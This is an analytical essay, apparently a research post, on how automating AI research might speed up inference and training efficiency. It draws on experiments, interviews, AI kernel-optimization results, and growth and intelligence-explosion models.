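Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a factor for extrapolation from small experiments to large runs. If a lab can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of its largest run as from a full-sized one, it can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant factor would not change their results. But if automated researchers got better at predicting large runs from small ones, the factor would grow, and the lab could run more useful experiments even on fixed hardware.

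*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small runs predict larger ones. The team, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They changed one or more parts of the model and measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the unchanged model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the changed model needs to reach it.

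| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings, which encode the order of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache | 0.67 | 0.93 |
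| Sparse attention, which skips many earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the changes in the first three rows as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale, and those in the last two as compute-dependent. But the combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. A lab that tested only the smaller model would have overestimated the gain for the larger one.

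The gains in the last two rows don't match the reported losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unchanged model, so by the study's definition its gain should be above 1, not 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same discrepancy. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to clearly helpful between two model sizes that are both very small by current standards, and a lab relying on the smaller test would have rejected it.

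Multi-query attention is a special case because it mainly benefits inference. In its original test, it made decoding about 12 times as fast and left training speed almost unchanged. An experiment that measures only training loss would not show the faster decoding.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the team's work. He writes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. The experiments don't show this, because the team did not test the two advances it ranks as largest, the Transformer and mixtures of experts. The team took its estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer from the 2017 paper that introduced it, which compared translation models.

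Small runs were enough for Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues to find that the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, although the predicted gain for the largest models remains very uncertain. Other ideas give no such early signal. For example, early rankings of 4-bit training recipes were misleading.

Some methods work only once a model is capable enough. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a researcher gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. More efficient training helps labs test such methods. If reaching GPT-3's capability takes a tenth of the compute it used to, a lab can run ten times as many experiments at that level with the same compute. T therefore stays in the ratio when an effect requires a certain level of capability, but drops out when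 the effect depends on the physical size of the run.

Josephson replies to Davidson's historical argument that "small" experiments have grown. A leading lab's small runs may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to show which compute-dependent ideas are promising without constant frontier runs. This explains how progress could continue while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. But if these mid-scale runs are informative because of the amount of physical compute they use, more efficient training would improve the models they produce without increasing the number of runs.

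Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found so many methods that help most at large scale because they were scaling up. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and could test them without needing them to work at ever larger scales. If so, past progress may understate what small experiments could achieve.

### What researchers expect from abundant labor

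Even if the number of experiments were fixed, better researchers might learn more from each one. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a hypothetical company that replaces every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labor. The company's compute for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and it has enough extra compute to run the copies.

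The researchers thought that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. With equal weights on labor and experiments, the production function gives a twofold speedup from 900 times as much labor when σ is 0.5, and a 20-fold speedup when σ is about 0.93. All their answers therefore imply that labor and experiments are complements, though the top of the range is close to the border at σ = 1. This calculation treats faster thinking as equivalent to more workers. The sample was also small, and Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional networks.

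They disagreed about how much compute better researchers could save:

- **Experiment design.** One thought people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better researchers might run many more of those.
- **Bugs.** Coding errors waste little time in large runs, because labs usually remove them at smaller scales first. One researcher expected a significant gain if "bugs" included experiments that ask the wrong question.
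- **Smaller tests.** Coding time often limits small experiments more than compute does, so abundant labor would allow many more of them. Their value would still depend on whether the results hold at larger scales.
- **Allocation of chips.** One saw little room for improvement because labs already manage their chips carefully. Another expected large gains from a company without the communication problems of human organizations.

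Stopping experiments early saves a limited amount of compute. Suppose 80 percent of a lab's experiments fail, and its researchers can recognize each failure a quarter of the way through. The average experiment then takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 times as much compute, so the lab can run 2.5 times as many. Even if researchers recognized failures immediately, the lab could run only five times as many. They would also sometimes stop an experiment that would have succeeded.

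One researcher pointed out that fine-tuning uses little compute and is limited more by talent, so a lab with abundant labor could produce many more specialized models. The same is true of work on prompts and the software around a model. A lab short of compute for experiments could shift effort to these projects, though they can't replace every kind of pretraining research.

### The slow-company thought experiment

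In the 2025 post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt approaches the question from the other direction, asking how much a lab would lose if its researchers were fewer, slower and less talented. He compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
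| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading lab | Similar to a leading lab that hired rapidly | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, which gives them 50 years of working time in one real year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, he expects a speedup of at least about 10 times, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would struggle but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why returns to labor drop off at the level of today's researchers.

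Complementarity between labor and compute provides an explanation for why losing labor would slow research more than adding labor would speed it up. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5 and they have equal weights, cutting labor to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while ten times as much labor makes it only 1.8 times faster. The benefit of extra labor would drop off at today's level because companies hire until labor and compute are roughly in balance.

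Greenblatt doubts that this objection matters much. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without making labor or compute useless, so he doesn't think the two must be balanced within a narrow range. A commenter replied that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow over that time. The thought experiment therefore can't resolve the question until it is clear which experiments count.

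Another commenter objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and that current methods aren't designed for that ratio. A normal pretraining run would not finish within SlowCorp's week. A fair comparison would use a company that had developed its methods under those conditions, and that company would do better. SlowCorp's weakness would then be poorer evidence of how much AutomatedCorp could gain.

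A commenter in the discussion also proposed getting around the shortage of near-frontier experiments by aiming for a smaller frontier. A lab could develop methods for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations, giving up a factor of 1,000 in size, so that many more of its experiments would be close to the target. The commenter estimated the sacrifice at slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress, but at a 2.7-fold yearly gain in training efficiency, it would be seven years. Automated researchers would have to speed up progress a great deal to make this worthwhile, though the lab could recover some of the loss by using the resulting methods in a larger run.

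### Trials with fixed experiment compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experiment compute better judgment can save. The benchmark has eight research tasks on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The person or AI model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI coder runs the experiments for everyone. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt on each task is the human baseline.

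Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, needing 2.3 times less compute than the baseline to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn treat this as equivalent to multiplying the compute for experiments. On that view, better judgment belongs on the same side of the ratio as T, and could help even if only near-frontier experiments counted.

This result concerns the quality of the researcher, while more efficient inference mainly adds quantity. The trial also tested quantity by making an older model, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments. The model had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could pause, unless the current experiment finished first. It then made more explicit predictions, set conditions for stopping experiments and read more of the literature. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would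 mean no gain.

Because these experiments were small, the extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53 percent, or about $140 if the average cost of an Opus 5.5 run also holds for the tasks in this comparison. Buying 38 percent more chip time would have cost $38. The price of thinking includes a profit margin, and better caching could lower it. In a training experiment that costs millions of dollars, the same thinking would add almost nothing to the total. Replacing experiments with thinking is therefore most attractive for large experiments, which the trial did not test.

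Researchers can also save compute by skipping experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. The models used some other methods poorly. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an idea during a run or repeated an experiment to check whether a small improvement was real.

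Results on these tasks were easier to measure than results in most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. More importantly for the dispute about T, no task required a method found in a small run to work in a much larger one.

In a trial described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR increased spending on AI agents that were trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. But the spending covered both the agents and their experiments, so the result does not show which of the two limited progress.

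Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. Using AI labor would make this cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. To find out whether T belongs in the ratio, a lab would also have to vary the size of the experiments and test the resulting methods in a large training run.

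## Whether automating research widens the gap

Estimates of how fast inference and training efficiency grow come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. AI researchers could raise both rates. If automation speeds up both kinds of progress by the same factor, it multiplies the existing gap between them. If it helps one kind more than the other, it could also close or reverse the gap.

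### Cheap tests and expensive ones

An automated researcher can improve a program by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping the change if it works. The fewer resources each test takes, the more changes it can try. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with optimizing inference than with designing architectures. They expect the same of elicitation, which means getting better results from a finished model, for example through prompts and tools.

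In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) makes a similar distinction. It expects some improvements to inference, elicitation and post-training to be cheap to verify, but a lab might have to spend millions of dollars on training compute before it knows how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model. Small test runs can sometimes replace the large one.

Inference improvements aren't always easier to test than training improvements. To test faster code for a training run, an engineer can check that it computes the same numbers and time a few steps. Distillation makes inference cheaper, but testing a new distillation recipe requires training a student model and measuring its quality. If AI helps first with work that takes little time and compute to verify, automation should speed up engineering for both inference and training. Inference efficiency would gain more than training efficiency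 only if engineering accounts for a larger share of its progress. That is uncertain, since Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the fall in inference costs.

### AI-written code for serving

Most published cases involve kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention on a chip. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote the company's production kernels. The rewrite and the model's other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving by 20 percent, so the same chips could do 1.25 times as much work.

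Sol also improved its own draft model for speculative decoding, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, started the training runs and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. This architecture research took unusually little compute because a draft model is small and a lab can score it by how much it speeds up generation.

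If the two gains are separate and multiply, the combined gain is about 1.44 times, or 0.36 log points. At the estimated rate of 1.17 log points a year, inference efficiency would grow by that much in less than four months. OpenAI doesn't say how long the work took or estimate what its engineers would have achieved without Sol, so we can't tell from these figures how much faster progress became. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), published a day later, adds that people led the process Sol worked within.

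In the same announcement, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the smallest model in the family, by 80 percent and left the price of Sol unchanged. Luna's price fell fivefold, or by 1.6 log points, which is more than four times the measured gain from the kernels and the draft model. OpenAI attributes the price cuts to years of improvements in how it builds and serves its models, so a study of prices alone could easily overstate what AI researchers contributed.

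Gains on individual kernels can be larger. OpenAI reports that on Jalapeño, its inference chip, AI-written code for some attention and mixture-of-experts blocks ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. These figures are for selected blocks, not a whole model. If a block takes half of a model's running time, making it 1.8 times as fast makes the model only 1.29 times as fast.

Agents can also write kernels with little human help. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents started with a plain implementation in the machine learning library PyTorch, a description of the workload, a benchmark and general instructions on optimization. They used about 1.9 billion tokens to produce much faster kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip, and nobody on the team wrote or tuned a kernel by hand. Those tokens would cost between $380 and $2,280 at Luna's new prices, depending on how many were output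 tokens, though the work may have needed a more expensive model.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) used a stronger baseline, the FlashInfer library of optimized kernels. For one type of attention layer, the agents made prefill much faster by replacing the main algorithm. They gained least on decode for the same type of layer, because FlashInfer's version was already close to the best approach they found. Kernels developed with human guidance were faster than those produced fully automatically.

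*FastKernels* (2026) warns that many benchmark speedups "break or vanish" in real inference systems because the benchmarks test kernels in isolation, with artificial inputs and weak baselines. Its 384 tasks compare each kernel with the one that production software uses and test it inside the full model. By that standard, OpenAI's 20 percent saving is better evidence of progress in inference efficiency than much larger speedups of single kernels.

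### AI-made gains in training

Some of the largest published gains are in training. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives 69.61x for Mythos 5 and 60.81x for Mythos Preview. It is unclear why the two figures for Mythos Preview differ.

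These results show that agents have become much better at optimizing training code, but they don't show that training at Anthropic has become 52 times as efficient. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the code starts at less than 2 percent of its best speed, and a lab's production code is unlikely to be that slow.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already worked on the code for a long time. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The record had fallen from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds, a 28-fold gain, before an AI system called Aster entered. *Aster* (2026) reports that the system cut the record to 95.2 seconds, mainly by making kernels load data more efficiently and avoid repeated calculations. Two earlier AI systems had improved the record by 0.9 and 1.3 percent, so the three together gained less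 than 4 percent.

METR compared agents with people on the same contest. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

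METR then ran six agents on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and spent more than $10,000. The agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000, equivalent to an improvement of at most about 1.2 percent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 percent of the best models' changes.

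Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, even though training takes less than two minutes. Training times vary, so the agents needed many training runs to confirm a small gain. METR also gave the agents constant access to a large group of chips and thinks they used it wastefully. A better setup would lower the cost, but METR doubts that it would increase the largest speedup the agents could reach.

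Agents have also improved a model's design, not just its code. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked on the architecture, training schedule and optimizer of a small language model. Each experiment was a five-minute run on one H100, scored by how well the model predicted text. Of the seven improvements the teams recorded, five changed the model or its training settings, including the starting values of its weights and the final learning rate. One tuned the compiled code, and one only remeasured the baseline to account for noise.

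Verifying architecture research can therefore take little compute if the models are small enough. A single chip can run 12 experiments of this size an hour. But some changes have different effects at different scales, so a lab would have to test the improvements again on larger models, which takes a lot of compute.

| AI system and task | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, serving kernels | Production system | 1.25 times as much work per chip |
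| GPT-5.6 Sol, draft model | Its own earlier draft model | More than 1.15 times |
| OpenAI's agents, selected blocks on Jalapeño | Code by human experts | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, small training program | Slow starting code | About 52 times |
| Aster, NanoGPT speedrun | Contest record | 1.02 times |

The starting code explains more of the variation in gains than whether the task was inference or training. The two production gains and the NanoGPT gain all came from improving code that people had already worked on, and the production gains were larger. That fits the idea that AI will help inference first, but OpenAI chose which successes to publish. A fair comparison would give the same agents equal budgets to improve one lab's serving and training systems.

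### How much is left to gain

The work that is easiest to verify often has the least room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50 percent efficiency, which can at most double in speed. Published training runs have used 30 to 55 percent of their chips' peak capacity, so perfect code would make them between 1.8 and 3.3 times as fast. Reducing weights from 4 bits to the minimum of one bit would cut the memory traffic for weights by at most a factor of four, even if the model lost no quality.

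At the estimated rate, inference efficiency doubles about every seven months. At five times that rate, a doubling would take six weeks.

Byrnes guesses that this kind of optimization might make a rough first version 20 times as efficient, and that a threefold gain could remain many months later. Neither gain can repeat every year on the same hardware. Some of this optimization also takes almost no research. In 2024, a contestant made the NanoGPT speedrun 9 percent faster by switching to a newer version of PyTorch, which was more than twice the combined gain from the three AI systems.

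Labs normally keep finding more to optimize because they keep buying new chips, which need new code. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would run out of things to optimize sooner, but it would still need kernels for new models. OpenAI used its Astra model to get three models outside the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. Agents that write kernels quickly could also help training research by making unusual architectures easier to test, since slow code can make a good design look bad.

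An agent's ability can limit optimization well before the hardware does. METR compares optimization to picking apples, where an agent can reach only those below a certain height. The agent picks these faster and more cheaply than a person, but running it again adds little because it has already picked the apples it can reach. A more capable model can reach higher, so progress would come in bursts after each new model.

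Progress from sources other than better kernels can go much further, since kernels could explain only a small part of the 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2. If AI automates the engineering first, inference efficiency may improve faster than training efficiency at first, then slow down while research into better architectures and data continues.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe a temporary acceleration of this kind as a growth spurt. In their model, overall efficiency A depends on two components, A₁ and A₂, and AI helps only with A₂. If both components are necessary and their compute costs add up, then

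1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so A is 1 and each component accounts for half the cost. The table shows what happens as AI improves A₂ while A₁ stays the same.

| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency | Share of cost from A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 20% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

The last column also shows how much of each small gain in A₂ carries over to overall efficiency. At a cost share of 20 percent, improving A₂ by 1 percent raises overall efficiency by about 0.2 percent. As A₂ improves, each further gain raises overall efficiency by less, and so does less to make the next generation of AI better at research.

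Cunningham and colleagues test whether the acceleration sustains itself by adding three terms and checking whether the sum is above 1. The first is how past progress on A₂ affects the pace of new progress. The second is the strength of the loop in which a better A₂ raises overall efficiency, which makes AI more capable, which speeds up work on A₂. The third is the change in how much of each gain reaches overall efficiency, which is negative here because the share of cost from A₂ keeps falling.

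Suppose the first term is 0.5 and the loop's strength is 4 times the cost share of A₂. At the start, the sum is 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so progress accelerates. Once A₂ has improved 2.3-fold, its cost share is 30 percent and the sum is 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 1. The acceleration then ends, with overall efficiency up by only 40 percent. It could resume only if AI also began to speed up progress on A₁.

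The formula doesn't fit every combination of improvements. Halving a model's size and doubling the speed of its code can multiply to a fourfold gain, because both savings apply to the same computation. Gains stall when improvements affect separate parts of the computation. In a reinforcement learning training step, for example, faster generation doesn't reduce the computation needed to update the weights.

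Research as a whole can stall in the same way if automation improves only inference efficiency. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights, the production function for research labor and experiments has the same form as the growth-spurt formula, so output levels off. OpenAI similarly expects that compute may become a more important constraint on its own research as agents remove other bottlenecks.

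### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli's October 2026 model also has two components, capability and efficiency, but both improve as AI advances. The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work AI does on them per unit of compute. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

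Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. This makes the tasks complements, so extra work on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. This elasticity is different from σ, which describes substitution between research labor and experiments.

Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks, even unlimited AI labor could raise research capacity to at most about 370 times what the people could achieve without AI, because they still have to do the other tenth. If AI can instead do nearly everything, but the chips supply only as much labor as 1,000 researchers, then the AI and 100 people together cannot exceed the capacity of 1,100 researchers. Further gains in capability would only spread the same AI labor over more tasks.

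A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli measures efficiency by the AI labor that the chips supply, and capability by the limit that human-only tasks place on research. For each, he calculates the returns to research, which is the number of times the measure doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion occurs in the model if both returns are above 1.

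Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which he measures by the number of staff at leading labs:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is equivalent to growth of 1.93 log points a year. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and leaves out the rest, because training compute would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

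He then estimates how a longer time horizon changes the share of tasks that only people can do. From human completion times on 96 METR tasks, he finds that this share falls 1.31 times as fast as the time horizon grows, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The human-only share therefore shrinks by 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 log points a year. Capability returns are

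1.16 / [(1 − 0.61) × 0.86] ≈ 3.5

His more precise figure is 3.45. The term 1 − 0.61 appears because the remaining human work is less of a constraint when tasks can more easily substitute for one another.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied all six inputs across their plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
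| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Both capability and efficiency were sufficient in 49 percent of simulations, only capability in 37 percent, only efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent, which Tadepalli considers a more robust finding than the 49 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development.

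### What the pooled efficiency rate hides

Tadepalli's model needs the growth rate of inference efficiency, but his figure of 0.92 combines one estimate for inference with three for training. The inference estimate of 1.17 log points has half the weight, and the others have a sixth each. They are 0.99 for language models, 0.09 for the scale-independent part of progress in language models, and 0.92 for image classifiers:

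1.17 / 2 + (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92) / 6 = 0.92

The training estimates cover about a decade and measure computation directly. Including them makes the figure less dependent on one study, but using them as evidence about inference efficiency is reasonable only if training and inference efficiency grow at similar rates.

| Efficiency rate | Log points per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's pool | 0.92 | 1.07 |
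| Inference only | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Average of the three training rates | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Inference, if training compute had not grown | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Using the inference rate alone raises returns to 1.36. With that estimate's margin of error, returns would exceed 1 in roughly three quarters of simulations, compared with 56 percent in Tadepalli's results. Using the three training rates alone would put returns below 1.

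The last row uses the earlier example of a lab whose distilled models improve more slowly because the training compute for its teacher models has stopped growing. Tadepalli makes this correction for capability but not for efficiency. If the correction also applies to efficiency, the condition that is already closer to failing would fail at the baseline.

The estimated returns also depend on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli's baseline counts only people. He uses a growth rate that includes experiment compute, 1.15 log points a year, as the upper end of his range. At that rate, returns would be 0.80 for the pool and 1.02 for inference alone.

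That is the only place where experiments affect his results. In the model itself, compute only runs AI researchers. The model would give the same result if inference efficiency alone tripled as it would if inference and training efficiency both tripled, although in the first case the lab would have three times as many researchers per experiment. The model therefore can't show whether the mismatch between researchers and experiments grows, or how much a shortage of experiments would slow research.

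In this model, it may matter which improvements AI finds first. If automated researchers are especially good at making inference more efficient, they help meet the condition that is more likely to fail. Tadepalli also suggests that policymakers who want to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency progress. A reduction of about 6 percent would be enough at his baseline, but about 26 percent would be needed if returns were 1.36.

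### A year of progress at five times the pace

Suppose automation makes both inference and training efficiency grow five times as fast for a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in April 2025 that an AI able to outperform the best human coders would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold. The figure is only illustrative, because their guess covered software progress as a whole and they have since replaced their forecasting model.

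If inference and training efficiency both grow five times as fast, the difference between their growth rates is also five times as large. Over the year, the ratio of inference to training efficiency, I/T, changes by a factor of e^(5 × gap), where the gap is the original difference. With σ at 0.5, the best ratio of researchers to experiments changes by the square root of that factor. The next table uses three published estimates of the gap.

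| Efficiency gap (log points per year) | Change in I/T at the ordinary pace | Change in I/T at five times the pace | Change in researchers per experiment at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.18 | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| +1.08 | 2.9 times | 220 times | 15 times |
| −1.13 | 0.32 times | 0.004 times | 0.06 times |

Depending on the estimate, a lab that began with 50 researchers per experiment and an even split of its chips would end the year with about 78, 740 or 3 researchers per experiment, and would give researchers 39, 6 or 94 percent of its chips, respectively. Faster progress thus widens the gap, whether it is positive or negative, and the disagreement between the estimates matters far more than it does at today's pace.

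Automation is unlikely to speed up both rates by exactly the same amount, however. If it multiplies the growth of inference efficiency by a and that of training efficiency by b, the new gap is

a × inference rate − b × training rate

The following table shows the result in log points per year, with inference efficiency growing by 1.17 at the ordinary pace.

| Ordinary gap | Both 5 times as fast | Inference 5 times, training 3 times | Inference 3 times, training 5 times |
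|---|---|---|---|
| +0.18 | +0.90 | +2.88 | −1.44 |
| +1.08 | +5.40 | +5.58 | +3.06 |
| −1.13 | −5.65 | −1.05 | −7.99 |

The smallest gap, +0.18, is the easiest to reverse. It would disappear if automation sped up training progress by 18 percent more than inference progress. A gap of −1.13 would disappear only if automation sped up inference progress about twice as much as training progress.

A lab also chooses what its AI researchers work on, and the easiest improvements to verify may not be the most valuable. The value of a 1 percent gain in either kind of efficiency depends on the share of research compute it affects, by the earlier rule for small changes. If AI researchers use 12 percent of research compute and experiments use 88 percent, a 1 percent gain in training efficiency adds about seven times as much to research as a 1 percent gain in inference efficiency. The lab would then have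 a strong reason to work on training even if each test took several times as much compute. Serving customers gives the lab a reason to work on inference instead, because more efficient inference also reduces the cost of everything it sells.

### Why the extreme cases are unlikely

A year of progress at five times the ordinary pace would have to raise inference efficiency about 350-fold, as much as five years at the ordinary pace. Limits on optimization make that hard to sustain. Doubling the speed of the code and reducing weights from 4 bits to 1 with no loss of quality would together contribute at most a factor of eight. The remaining factor of more than 40 would have to come mainly from smaller models and shorter answers.

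This is especially implausible with a gap of +1.08, because training efficiency would rise only 1.6-fold in the same year. On fixed hardware, the lab would then have only slightly better teachers to distill from.

With a gap of −1.13, training efficiency would have to rise about 99,000-fold in a year. Better use of the chips could contribute a factor of about three. If smaller models had to supply the whole gain, a model would have to shrink more than 300-fold without losing performance, and it would probably reach the minimum size for its capabilities well before that. Better data and post-training could provide some of the gain, but a lab would still have to test them on models large enough to show the effect.

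Even the gap of +0.18 assumes that inference efficiency rises 350-fold and training efficiency 140-fold. Its effect on I/T looks modest only because these two gains nearly cancel out. If ceilings ended the acceleration after three months, I/T would change over those months by factors of about 1.3, 3.9 and 0.24 for the three gaps, instead of 2.5, 220 and 0.004.
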